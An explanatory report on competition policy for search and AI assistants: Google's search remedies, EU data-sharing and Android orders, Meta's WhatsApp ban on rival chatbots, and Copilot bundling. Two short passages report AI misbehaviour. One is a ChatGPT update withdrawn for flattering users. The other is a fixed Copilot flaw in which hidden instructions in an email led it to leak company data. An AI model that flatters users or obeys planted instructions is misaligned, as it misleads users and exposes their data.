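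Google wants the court to throw out the whole verdict, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has also told the trial court that the enforcers are demanding measures beyond the remedies order.

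The experiment supports Google's argument about quality, because nearly all Google users chose it when asked. But most of them had never used Bing for long, and many who did try it kept using it. The states are right that Google's payments for default placement keep users from learning about the alternative. Banning the payments would only help if Apple and other companies then chose a different default, which Cue's testimony makes doubtful.

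Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as early as 9 December 2026.

### Europe's order to share search data

Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act has required Google to share search data with rival search engines. The dataset Google offered included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). Google released the data once a quarter, and it was 4.5 months old on average when buyers received it.

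This protected privacy by removing the searches that rivals needed most. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* puts the loss at 90–100% of unique searches. Google also refused to let chatbot providers take part, and hardly anyone used the dataset.

On 16 July 2026 the Commission issued a binding decision on how Google must share the data. Chatbots with a search function now qualify to receive it if they have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and meet the other conditions. A company must either have offered search in the EU for two years or be a newer firm with more than €50 million in investment. Google may charge for its extra costs and a reasonable return, but usually not for what the data is worth to the buyer. Each company can receive data for up to five years, and the data can be as little as a week old.

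Under the Commission's privacy method, Google must remove names, exact times and anything else that would link one person's searches to each other, because a series of searches can identify someone. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon traced one set to a woman in Georgia.

Google must also remove unusually long searches and those that contain rare terms, such as full names or street addresses. A search that nobody else has made can stay in the dataset if its words are common. Each user must belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Buyers must pass independent audits and promise not to try to identify anyone.

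Google's Kent Walker said that "Europeans' private searches would be exposed to unfamiliar companies", according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026). The risk is real, because even a single search with no name attached can reveal something private. But Walker ignores how much the filters and audits reduce that risk. In May, Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, did not oppose the draft measures but urged the Commission to monitor them closely. The same method might not make data anonymous in other cases.

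DuckDuckGo, by contrast, complains that buyers of Google's search data have to pass outside audits, while nobody independent checks Google's figures on its costs and on how much data its filters remove (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). This is a serious gap because Google could make the dataset less useful by overstating its costs or filtering out too much data.

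Google is due to begin sharing data in January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). It challenged the order in court on 29 September 2026, warning of "irreversible harm" (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). Google also asked the court to suspend the order in the meantime, as The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

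Chatbot companies may use the data to find better web pages for their answers, but not to train general-purpose AI models. Even this limited use could help them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in 2025 that Google had refused to supply OpenAI with search results, and that OpenAI was years away from answering 80% of searches with its own technology.

### What a chatbot learns from its users

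A search company can learn from a click which of several pages a person found promising. A chat is longer but often harder to learn from. If a user asks a chatbot about a drug's side effects, says thanks and leaves, the developer doesn't know whether the answer was correct.

Early chatbots needed little data on human preferences. In 2022 OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to follow instructions using about 13,000 prompts with example answers and 33,000 prompts for which paid workers had ranked the model's answers. People preferred answers from a small version trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so usage helped OpenAI learn what people ask for, but a rival could afford to buy a dataset of that size.

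More feedback can also make a chatbot worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it made the chatbot flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Usage data is more valuable when users quickly show whether an answer worked. The code editor Cursor suggests the next piece of code, which a programmer accepts or ignores. In September 2025 the company said that its suggestion model handled over 400 million requests a day and that it used programmers' responses to retrain the model. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. This resembles Google's feedback loop. AI agents that book trips or fix software could produce similar data, because a booking, for example, either goes through or fails.

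So far, having the most users has not given one company a lasting lead in model quality. Stanford University's AI Index reported that the gap between the first and tenth models on a popular public ranking shrank from 11.9% to 5.4% in the year to early 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched one of OpenAI's best models on several maths and coding tests in January 2025, before its chatbot had a large audience. Anthropic's Claude was already among the leading models when the company still excluded most consumers' chats from training.

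This is good evidence that a company can build a leading model without having the most user chats, but weaker evidence that chats are worthless, because companies also learn from one another's published methods and train on much of the same public text. A challenger can even train its model on a rival model's answers. General tests may also miss small improvements that ordinary users notice, such as better guesses about what a vague question means.

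The money part of Google's loop may carry over to chatbots better than the data part. A chatbot company with more revenue can buy more computing power, hire experts to write training examples and pay phone makers for placement. As with Bing, people may never find out that they would like another chatbot better if one is already on their phone. Each additional chat uses computing power, so free users help fund the next placement payment only if advertising or subscriptions earn more than their chats cost. Mehta's judgment bars Google from buying exclusive placement for Gemini, but it does not bind other AI companies.

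## Meta's exclusion of rival AI assistants from WhatsApp

Meta owns WhatsApp, so it can show its AI assistant to the app's users without paying anyone, whereas Google pays Apple billions of dollars to be the default search engine on iPhones. WhatsApp users could also use ChatGPT and other rival assistants inside the app until Meta banned them in January 2026. Competition authorities in Italy, Brazil, Türkiye and the EU ordered Meta to restore the rivals' access.

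### Chatbots as WhatsApp contacts

Airlines, banks and shops use WhatsApp's business API to connect their own software to the app, so customers can message them as they would a friend. AI companies used the same API for their assistants. A person could send a question to an assistant's phone number and get an answer from the company's computers without installing a new app.

The AI companies paid nothing for this. *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner* (Gomes, 2026), a decision for CADE, Brazil's competition authority, explains why. Meta charged businesses for advertisements, order updates and login codes, but let them answer customers free for 24 hours after each customer message because it expected the same businesses to send paid messages too. A chatbot only replies to users, so it never had to send a paid message.

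OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025) reports that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. Microsoft's *Copilot is leaving WhatsApp and other messaging apps* gives the number for Copilot only as "millions". Smaller companies relied on WhatsApp more heavily. Two of them, Luzia and Zapia, told CADE that most of their Brazilian users reached them through it.

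Meta launched its own assistant, Meta AI, inside WhatsApp in October 2024. It has a button in the app, and people can bring it into a group chat by typing its name. Meta said at the time that nearly 500 million people a month used Meta AI across its apps.

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business API. The new terms banned AI companies from offering an assistant through the API if AI was the "primary" product, which Meta could determine "in its sole discretion". An airline could still use a chatbot to answer questions about baggage, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT. The ban applied immediately to newcomers and from 15 January 2026 to companies already on WhatsApp. It did not affect Meta AI, which is part of WhatsApp and doesn't need the API.

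### How the ban uses WhatsApp's network effect

An AI assistant used alone lacks the strong direct network effect that messaging has. Meta can use its strong position in messaging to favor Meta AI by deciding which assistants people can use inside WhatsApp.

Suppose WhatsApp is worth 8 points to a user because all their friends are on it, and another messaging app is worth 5. Meta AI is worth 3 points and a rival assistant is worth 5, but the inconvenience of opening the rival in a separate app takes away some of its value.

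| What the user does | Total value |
|---|---|
| Uses the rival assistant inside WhatsApp (before the ban) | 8 + 5 = 13 |
| Uses Meta AI inside WhatsApp | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| Keeps WhatsApp and opens the rival separately, with a nuisance of 1 | 8 + 5 − 1 = 12 |
| Keeps WhatsApp and opens the rival separately, with a nuisance of 2.5 | 8 + 5 − 2.5 = 10.5 |
| Moves to a messaging app that includes the rival | 5 + 5 = 10 |

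The user chooses the better assistant before the ban, but settles for Meta AI afterward if using a separate app is enough of a nuisance. Switching to another messaging app is not worthwhile in either case, so Meta does not lose this user because of the ban.

Gomes similarly reasons that removing a feature people like would normally be bad business, but can make sense for a company that offers a similar feature itself and whose users have few alternatives. Luzia and Zapia told CADE that 99% of Brazilians with smartphones have WhatsApp installed, and that 97% of those users open it daily or almost daily.

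The size of the effect depends on how inconvenient a separate app is. Somebody who writes code with ChatGPT all day will install its app, but somebody who asks a question once a week may just use Meta AI in WhatsApp. In Brazil a separate app can also cost money, because mobile operators often don't count WhatsApp use toward a customer's data allowance, a practice called zero-rating, but do count use of a separate chatbot app. Gomes thought this gave people a reason to stay with whatever assistant WhatsApp offered.

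Luzia and Zapia accused Meta of "embrace, extend, and extinguish", a phrase from the US antitrust case against Microsoft. They said Meta invited AI companies to build on its apps, launched a competing assistant, and then shut the others out. Gomes cites a public statement by Mark Zuckerberg as evidence that Meta encouraged outside AI services. Facebook had earlier treated developers in a similar way, opening its friend lists to other apps and then cutting off Vine.

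### Italy, Brazil and the fee

Italy acted first because the Italian Competition Authority (2025) had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta was abusing its position by building Meta AI into WhatsApp. It added the new terms to the case in November and ordered Meta to suspend them on 24 December. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, one of the authority's concerns was that rivals would miss an "unrepeatable" opportunity to train their models. This is a weaker reason than the loss of users, and a weak one in itself, since several companies have built leading models without a large audience.

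In Brazil, CADE's investigators suspended the ban on 12 January 2026, three days before it was due to take full effect, and set a fine of R$250,000 for each day that Meta disobeyed. Meta persuaded a federal court to lift the suspension while it appealed. The court reversed itself on 3 March, and the next day CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld the suspension.

Meta readmitted rival AI assistants to WhatsApp but charged them for each answer. The fee began in Italy on 16 February. On 4 March Meta announced that it would readmit rivals in the rest of the European Economic Area (EEA), and it began charging there and in Brazil a week later. Blockport's *Meta to open WhatsApp Business API to rival AI chatbots in Brazil* (2026) gives the Brazilian price as $0.0625 per message. Sarram (2025), whose company sells AI customer service for WhatsApp, reports in *WhatsApp AI policy in 2026* that European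 prices ranged from about $0.06 to $0.15.

Ten answers a day, or 300 a month, would cost the AI company $18.75 per user at the Brazilian price and $45 at 15 cents a message. If the assistant splits each answer into three messages, the cost triples. ChatGPT's standard subscription was $20 a month in 2025, but most people use the free version, and no company could cover these fees for nonpaying users for long.

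In April 2026 CADE ruled that the fee broke its order. Meta argued that the order only prevented it from excluding chatbots, and that its price was reasonable and in line with those of other platforms. CADE answered that a high enough price can have the same effect as a ban, and kept the daily fine in place until Meta complied.

Yet Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), as updated on 15 October, still listed Brazil among the countries where Meta charges. Meta had stopped charging in the EEA, including Italy, on 13 May, before the EU ordered it to. The size of the penalties may explain the difference. The Brazilian fine comes to about R$91 million a year. The EU can impose a penalty of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day it disobeys an order. For Meta, the maximum would be more than $20 million a day, based on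 its 2024 revenue.

### The EU's legal test

European antitrust cases are too slow to help a start-up that loses its main route to customers. *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites a study that found investigations take almost four years on average. The case about Google's shopping results began in 2010, led to a decision in 2017 and ended in court in 2024.

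Interim measures are temporary orders that a competition authority can make while it investigates. To impose them under EU law, the European Commission has to show that the company appears at first sight to have broken competition law, and that the matter is urgent because competition could suffer serious and irreparable harm. Kirkwood notes that national authorities face a lower threshold, which helps explain why Italy moved faster.

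Gomes borrows a rule for such decisions from a note Juliette Caminade wrote for the OECD. An authority should intervene early when the harm it expects from wrongly waiting is greater than the harm it expects from wrongly intervening. If *p* is the probability that the conduct is illegal, *H* the irreparable harm from allowing illegal conduct to continue, and *C* the irreparable harm from stopping legal conduct, the authority should act when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If *H* is three times *C*, a probability above 25% is enough. The EU test is stricter because the Commission must meet each condition separately, so it cannot make up for a weak legal case by showing that the possible harm is large.

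Before the Meta case, the Commission had imposed interim measures only once since the current rules took effect in 2004, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*.

### The Commission's order

The Commission opened its investigation on 4 December 2025 and warned Meta on 9 February 2026 that it might impose interim measures. After Meta replaced the ban with a fee, the Commission sent a second warning on 15 April. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026) reports that the Commission extended its case to Italy at that stage and held a hearing on 5 May. Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Meta then offered a month of free access, but this did not satisfy the Commission.

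On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free access, within five working days. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) sets out its reasoning:

1. WhatsApp appears to have dominated consumer messaging in the EEA since at least January 2023. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, an analysis by a law firm, adds that the Commission relied on WhatsApp's large user base and strong network effects.
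2. Meta appears to have abused this position by denying rivals access to a channel that it had developed for other companies and had already opened to them. The later fee was, in practice, equivalent to the ban.
3. The market for AI assistants is growing quickly, and small companies can still challenge large ones. If they lose access to WhatsApp now, a ruling several years later may come too late.

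The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation, or June 2029 at the latest. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said that without it the market "could have tipped" (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). She called the remedy simple because Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing.

The claim that the market would tip toward Meta AI is less convincing, because assistants lack messaging's network effect. Even if Meta AI gained a large lead through WhatsApp, a better assistant could still attract its users later, unless habit or Meta AI's memory of them kept them from trying it. The claim that small companies would close is more plausible. If Luzia went out of business in 2026, a ruling against Meta in 2029 would come too late to save it.

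The Commission used ordinary antitrust law because, as Steptoe points out, the Digital Markets Act's duty to connect with rival messaging apps does not require WhatsApp to let AI assistants use its business API.

### Meta's defence

Meta said that AI chatbots had "put a strain on our systems", according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). It told CADE that it had built the API for businesses to serve their customers, that chatbots had sent far more traffic than it expected, and that WhatsApp had suffered three outages as a result. Gomes found no technical evidence connecting the outages to the chatbots. Meta had also let the chatbots stay for three months after announcing the ban, and he knew of no reports of damage in Italy, where they had remained. Meta was willing to carry the same messages for a fee, which suggests that it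 had enough capacity or could afford to add more.

Meta's objection to free access is stronger. It complained that the Commission was letting "some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for nothing, at the expense of European businesses that pay (Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). When Meta said this in June, ordinary businesses could also answer their customers for free, but on 1 October 2026 Meta resumed charging them for each answer. A hotel in Madrid must now pay to answer a guest's question on WhatsApp, while OpenAI could answer questions there for free.

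The Commission could have let Meta charge AI companies the same price it charges hotels. But an assistant may answer one person hundreds of times a month, while a hotel answers a guest a few times a year, so a price that is trivial for the hotel could drive the assistant off WhatsApp. A better test of fairness would be whether Meta AI could pay the same fee for each answer and remain free to users. If it could not, the fee would exclude even a rival as efficient as Meta. The Commission could also have limited free access to small companies, which would have addressed much of Meta's complaint about OpenAI.

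Meta's third argument is that assistants do not need WhatsApp. Kirkwood reports that Meta said the Commission "incorrectly assumes the WhatsApp Business API is a key distribution channel". People can use ChatGPT through its own app or website, and Meta told CADE how many people used the separate apps of Luzia and Zapia.

According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission's full decision, published on 20 October 2026, rejects Meta's three main arguments: that rivals did not need access, that technical pressure justified the ban, and that the fee had restored real access.

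### How many users the rivals lost

Meta is probably right that WhatsApp was not essential to OpenAI. BGR's *50M People Use ChatGPT On WhatsApp* compares the 50 million people who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp with ChatGPT's total of more than 700 million weekly users in October 2025. That is about 7%, and some of the 50 million presumably also used ChatGPT's own app.

OpenAI has not said how many of its WhatsApp users it lost. Users who wanted to keep their conversations had to create a ChatGPT account and link it to WhatsApp before 15 January. After that date the conversations would not transfer automatically, and OpenAI said that WhatsApp had no way to export them. Users who missed the deadline would have to start again, so they had one less reason to move to ChatGPT's own app.

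ChatGPT has been unavailable on WhatsApp since 15 January 2026, according to OpenAI's help page *1-800-ChatGPT*. If OpenAI chooses to stay off WhatsApp even where access is free, it will be hard to argue that the company needs it.

Luzia and Zapia, by contrast, say that WhatsApp was their main route to users. Neither their claim nor Meta's figures on their separate apps establish how many people would follow them elsewhere. Gomes left this question to CADE's full investigation and said that CADE could review the measure if it found that most people already used the separate apps. To find out, CADE can ask the companies how many users they lost while the ban or the fee applied in Brazil.

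The ban remains in force in most of the world, including the United States and Mexico, because Meta admits general-purpose assistants only where the law requires it. The Turkish Competition Authority's *It was Decided to Initiate an Investigation and Impose an Interim Measure* (2026) announced a similar order in June, and Meta has allowed free access in Türkiye since 15 October. Jornal de Brasília's *Reino Unido investiga Meta por bloquear outros assistentes de IA no WhatsApp* (2026) reported on 9 December that the British competition authority had opened its own investigation.

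### Does access have to be indispensable?

EU law does not normally require a dominant company to share what it has built. A rival that asks for access for the first time usually has to show that it cannot compete without that access, which ChatGPT plainly could not show about WhatsApp. Steptoe explains that the threshold is lower when a company withdraws access it has already given, especially to something it chose to open to others.

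A 2025 ruling by the EU Court of Justice helps the Commission. Google had refused to let an app for finding electric-car chargers run on Android Auto, its system for car screens. The court held that such a refusal can be abusive even if access is not indispensable, provided the owner developed the platform "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it". Wolters Kluwer's article applies this to WhatsApp's business API, which exists so that other companies can use it. Meta can reply that it built the API for companies that serve their own customers, not for companies whose product is an AI assistant. The court also accepted that a platform's owner may ask for appropriate payment for the extra work of admitting an app, which gives Meta some support for charging a fee.

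Steptoe still expects the final decision to depend on whether assistants need the API or merely find it attractive, and on whether losing it eliminates effective competition. The Commission would find it hard to show that ChatGPT needs the API, but easier to show this for small assistants that found most of their users on WhatsApp.

Meta's law firm, Slaughter and May, says Meta appealed against the interim measures to the EU's General Court in August 2026. The appeal does not suspend the order by itself. One precedent favours Meta. In 2001 the Commission ordered IMS Health, a company that sold data on medicine sales, to let competitors license its way of dividing Germany into sales areas. The court suspended the order within months because it had serious doubts about the Commission's legal reasoning and did not think the harm was irreparable. The Commission later withdrew the order.

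However, IMS Health had never licensed its system to those competitors, whereas Meta had let AI companies use the API until it changed its terms. Restoring an old arrangement is less intrusive than creating a new one. The Commission's case is again weaker on irreparable harm, because it has to show that companies would disappear or permanently lose ground, and the largest of them were growing quickly without WhatsApp. In *A rare show of force* (2026), Houthoff, another law firm, expects that a defeat for the Commission would strengthen calls for a lower threshold.

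## Gemini and Copilot as built-in parts of phones and office software

Meta AI reaches people through the apps they use to message friends, while Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot come with their phones, computers and work software. This gives Google and Microsoft three advantages over a company such as OpenAI: the assistant is already on the device, it can use the mail, files and calendar that customers keep with the same company, and its price can be included in a subscription they already pay for.

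### Preinstallation, personal data and price

About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone, according to the European Commission, and Google can put Gemini on these phones before they are sold. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that Google was paying Samsung a monthly fee for each device that came with Gemini. The US judgment on Google's search defaults bans exclusive deals for Gemini but allows payments like this. New Windows laptops have had a Copilot key since 2024. In autumn 2025, Microsoft announced that it would automatically install its Microsoft 365 Copilot app on Windows computers that had its office software, except in the European Economic Area.

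An assistant is also more useful if it can read the user's email. In Workspace, Google's office software, Gemini can summarise a long email thread or draft a document from stored files. Copilot does the same in Microsoft 365, which includes Word, Excel and Outlook. ChatGPT and Claude can read mail and files in both, but users have to connect their accounts first, and some employers don't allow it. Gemini's advantage is larger on Android, where several functions work only for Gemini. For example, if a user's partner sends a message asking about a flight, Google's software can find the flight number in the user's email and offer it unprompted.

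The third advantage is a combined price. In January 2025 Google stopped selling Gemini as an add-on to its main Workspace plans and included it in all of them. On one popular plan, a business had paid $12 a month for each employee, or $32 with Gemini. Afterwards every business on that plan paid $14, whether or not it wanted Gemini. A rival that charges $20 per employee has to compete with an assistant that the business has already bought.

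Suppose the built-in assistant is worth 3 points to a user and a rival is worth 5, as in the earlier chatbot example. Access to mail and files adds 1.5 points to the built-in assistant, and paying for a separate subscription takes 1 point from the rival. The user then gets 4.5 points from the built-in assistant and 4 from the rival. If the rival had the same access to mail and files, it would win by 5.5 to 4.5. If it were free instead, it would win by 5 to 4.5. In this example, a regulator would have to remove only one of the two advantages for the rival to win. The calculation leaves out preinstallation, because of which many people never compare the two assistants.

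### The Copilot price rise in Australia

Australia's consumer and competition regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft on 27 October 2025 over how it added Copilot to Microsoft 365 plans for home users. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* puts the number of affected subscribers at about 2.7 million.

Microsoft added Copilot to these plans on 31 October 2024. In a blog post and two emails, it told subscribers with automatic renewal that they would pay more from their next renewal unless they cancelled. It did not mention its "Classic" plans, which kept the old features and price, without Copilot. Subscribers could find these plans only by going to their account page, selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft hid the Classic plans to keep more people on the more expensive ones. The ACCC learned where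 the Classic plans were from consumers who had started to cancel.

Microsoft made similar changes in other countries in January 2025. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes* (Subscription Insider) give the British prices.

| Plan | Classic, without Copilot | With Copilot | Difference |
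|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, Australia, per year | A$109 | A$159 | A$50 |
| Family, Australia, per year | A$139 | A$179 | A$40 |
| Personal, UK, per year | £59.99 | £84.99 | £25 |
| Family, UK, per month | £7.99 | £10.49 | £2.50 |

Suppose the office apps are worth A$200 a year to an Australian on the Personal plan, and Copilot is worth A$20. The plan with Copilot costs A$159, so it leaves them A$61 better off than having no subscription. The Classic plan, which lacks Copilot, costs A$109 and leaves them A$91 better off. A subscriber who knows about both plans picks Classic, but one who thinks the only alternative is to cancel keeps the plan with Copilot, even though they would not have paid the extra A$50 for Copilot separately. Microsoft then gains a paying Copilot customer who did not choose Copilot.

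If all 2.7 million subscribers renewed with Copilot, they would pay Microsoft roughly an extra A$108–135 million a year. If a third of them would have picked Classic had they known about it, Microsoft gained about A$36–45 million a year by not telling them. The maximum penalty for each breach is A$50 million or three times the gain, whichever is greater, or 30% of turnover if the court cannot work out the gain. Unlike LinkedIn's settlement over its reminder emails, a penalty near the maximum would therefore be larger than the gain from the conduct.

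In November 2025 Microsoft apologised to the subscribers and offered to refund the price difference to those who moved to a Classic plan by the end of the year. The ACCC is also asking the Federal Court for penalties and compensation. The case appears to be ongoing, with no judgment or settlement reported as of early December 2026.

Other regulators have responded differently to the same practice. New Zealand's Commerce Commission decided not to investigate it (Gelling, *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator*, 2025). Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a consumer-law investigation on 27 July 2026. The CMA expects to gather evidence until December and has not yet found that Microsoft broke the law (CMA, *Microsoft*, 2026).

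Consumer law can make Microsoft tell people about a cheaper plan, but it doesn't require it to offer one. Microsoft has already stopped selling the Classic plans to new customers. That change matters more to companies with rival assistants than the wording of two emails, because new subscribers pay for Copilot however clearly Microsoft describes its prices.

### Copilot at work

The CMA is examining the bundling itself in a separate case about software for businesses and public bodies. More than 20 million people in the UK use Microsoft's software at work, according to the CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026), which opened the case in May. The CMA asked for evidence on all three advantages: whether default settings steer people to Microsoft's products, whether rivals get worse technical access, and whether bundled prices make it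 pointless to buy from anyone else. It noted that AI features that learn from use become more valuable the longer people use them, so an early lead gained through a default could last.

The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, would give Microsoft "strategic market status". This status would let the CMA set rules for Microsoft without first proving that the company had harmed anyone. Ingham (2026) reports in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* that the regulator cited barriers to switching.

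The European Commission has already objected to Microsoft selling Teams, its video-meeting and chat app, as part of its office package. In response, Microsoft made binding commitments to sell versions of the package without Teams at a suitably lower price, to make rival apps work better with its software, and to let customers take their data elsewhere. A similar rule for Copilot would have to specify the discount. If Microsoft sold a plan without Copilot for only $1 less, almost nobody would buy it, and rivals would be no better off.

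### Opening Android to rival assistants

The EU has gone furthest on access to the phone. The Digital Markets Act requires Google to give other companies the same use of Android's functions as its own services have, free of charge. The Commission began proceedings in January 2026 to specify what this means for AI, and issued its binding decision on 16 July. The decision covers 11 functions, which fall into four groups:

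- **Starting the assistant.** Users will be able to call a rival by voice, even when the screen is off, or by holding down the home button.
- **Knowing the context.** With the user's consent, a rival can use what is on the screen, data that apps store on the phone, and the microphone and camera.
- **Acting in apps.** A rival can send a message, add a calendar entry or change a phone setting. It can also operate an app in a hidden window, for instance to order the items on a shopping list while the user does something else.
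- **Using the hardware.** A rival can run its own AI models on the phone, or Google's preinstalled ones, under the same conditions as Google.

Google also has to open some of its own phone apps, including Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Maps, to rivals. This removes much of its advantage in personal data on Android, though the decision doesn't cover Workspace on a laptop. Phone makers can still choose which assistant to preinstall and charge for the placement, so Google can keep paying them for it.

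Google must make most of the changes in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their names at once. The delay is unfortunate because this function would make multihoming easy. A user could ask one assistant to play music and another to answer an email without changing any settings.

*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, called the draft of these measures "substantive and well-targeted". The final version appeared two weeks after the paper, and in it the Commission added a condition that lets Google require rivals to pass a security and privacy certification for five of the functions, including control of other apps and access to those apps' data.

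Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that these five functions are the ones a rival needs most. Independent bodies can also certify rivals, but Google approves those bodies and appoints the one that hears appeals. Google can also suspend a certified rival if it has evidence of serious and immediate harm to users. Some criteria are vague, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission said that a gatekeeper must not decide which companies benefit from access.

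Some check is reasonable, because an assistant that can operate a banking app unseen could do far more damage than faulty headphones. But Google should not control the check on its own competitors. The Commission has limited the problem by giving Google four weeks to assess each application and forbidding it to add commercial conditions. How much certification delays rivals will depend on the terms, which Google must publish in draft by 1 February 2027.

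Google has appealed against this decision and the one on search data. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* quotes Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, as saying this decision would "weaken vital security protections on Android". Google also argues that Android is already open. It is open in that anyone can install ChatGPT on an Android phone, but the installed app could not use the functions the Commission listed. According to the European Commission, the proceedings themselves carry no fine, so the Commission would have to open a separate case to punish Google for disobeying.

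### Personal agents

Access to other apps has become more important since mid-2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI released personal AI agents that carry out tasks for consumers, such as booking a restaurant or comparing insurance plans. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* points out that an agent becomes more useful as it gets more data, which may include passwords, bank records and health information. A company that already holds the user's mail and payment details therefore has an early advantage.

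The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, lists the products that each large company can connect to its AI assistant or use to promote it. Its report, *New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers*, counts 29 for Google, including Android, Gmail, Maps and YouTube, and 18 for Microsoft, including Windows, Excel, LinkedIn and Xbox. Colville (2026) presents the report in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*.

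These numbers illustrate how many ways the two companies can reach a user, but they are a poor measure of market power. The count gives Google News the same weight as Android, and it treats the Xbox console and the console's operating system as two of Microsoft's 18 products. Android and Gmail probably matter more to a personal agent than the other 27 Google products combined.

Colville fears that one or a few companies will decide what people buy and from whom. A dominant agent could charge shops high commissions, favour advertisers, or help sellers use personal data to set each customer's price. The first two are plausible because Google and Amazon already charge sellers for prominence. But these are predictions about agents that are only months old, in a market that no company yet dominates. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* describes a similar warning from France's competition authority,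 in an advisory opinion that accuses no company of breaking the law.

In its response to an EU review of the Digital Markets Act, the Open Markets Institute asked the Commission to designate dominant assistants and agents as "virtual assistants" immediately. According to *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?*, designation would require the owner of an operating system to show users a choice of agents. The law now requires only that users can uninstall an agent that isn't essential. A choice screen would probably do little for Bing but might do more for ChatGPT, which many Android users already know.

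A newsletter from the Open Markets Institute proposes that platforms such as Amazon admit all agents on equal terms, and that a neutral body certify the agents' security. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site, citing risks to customers' data. Neutral certification would make it harder for platforms to use security as a pretext for excluding agents, and it would suit Android better than a scheme that Google oversees. The institute would apply the same rules to new agent companies, including OpenAI. In an earlier report for the institute, *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard argues that an agent should either serve its user or make clear that it serves a company.

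An agent doesn't have to belong to a large platform. OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent, lets people combine a model from one company with apps from others. Tech Policy Press' *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* concedes that its users must manage more of the security risk themselves. The article also argues that a platform that never lets rivals in can avoid the scrutiny Meta attracted when it removed them from WhatsApp. That is a good reason for a separate duty to open Android to rivals.

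### The case for building assistants in

Most people don't want to assemble an agent from parts. With a built-in assistant, they have no accounts to connect and no second subscription to manage. The Workspace price change shows that a bundle can be much cheaper for customers who want everything in it. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) accepts that integration can provide a coherent service at lower cost but adds that it can make switching harder.

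The security argument has some merit too. If Google already stores a person's email, connecting a rival assistant gives another company a copy, while using Gemini does not. But keeping everything with one company does not make an assistant safe. In June 2025 researchers disclosed an already fixed flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that had let an attacker extract a company's data just by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions.

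A white paper by ICLE, a research centre that is often sceptical of antitrust intervention, emphasises that AI companies compete strongly and that new ones spread by putting their assistants on many platforms at once. This supports leaving prices and bundles alone for now. It is a weaker argument against the Android decision, because rivals can spread through other companies' platforms only if those companies allow it.

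### Installed, used and chosen

When Microsoft announced the consumer changes, it said Copilot would become available to most of its 84 million consumer subscribers. That counts everyone with access, whether or not they used it. On a Family plan, only the person who pays for the subscription can use Copilot.

Most business customers took Microsoft's office software without the full version of Copilot, which they had to buy separately, usually for $30 a month per employee. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million Copilot licences of this kind, about 3% of its more than 450 million paid business subscriptions to Microsoft 365. The price partly explains the low uptake, since Australian families got Copilot for about A$3 a month.

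Even people with a Copilot licence may use it little. Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave Copilot to about 1,000 staff in late 2024, and they used it a little more than once per working day on average. Most had volunteered for the trial, so a typical employee might have used it less, though Copilot has improved since then.

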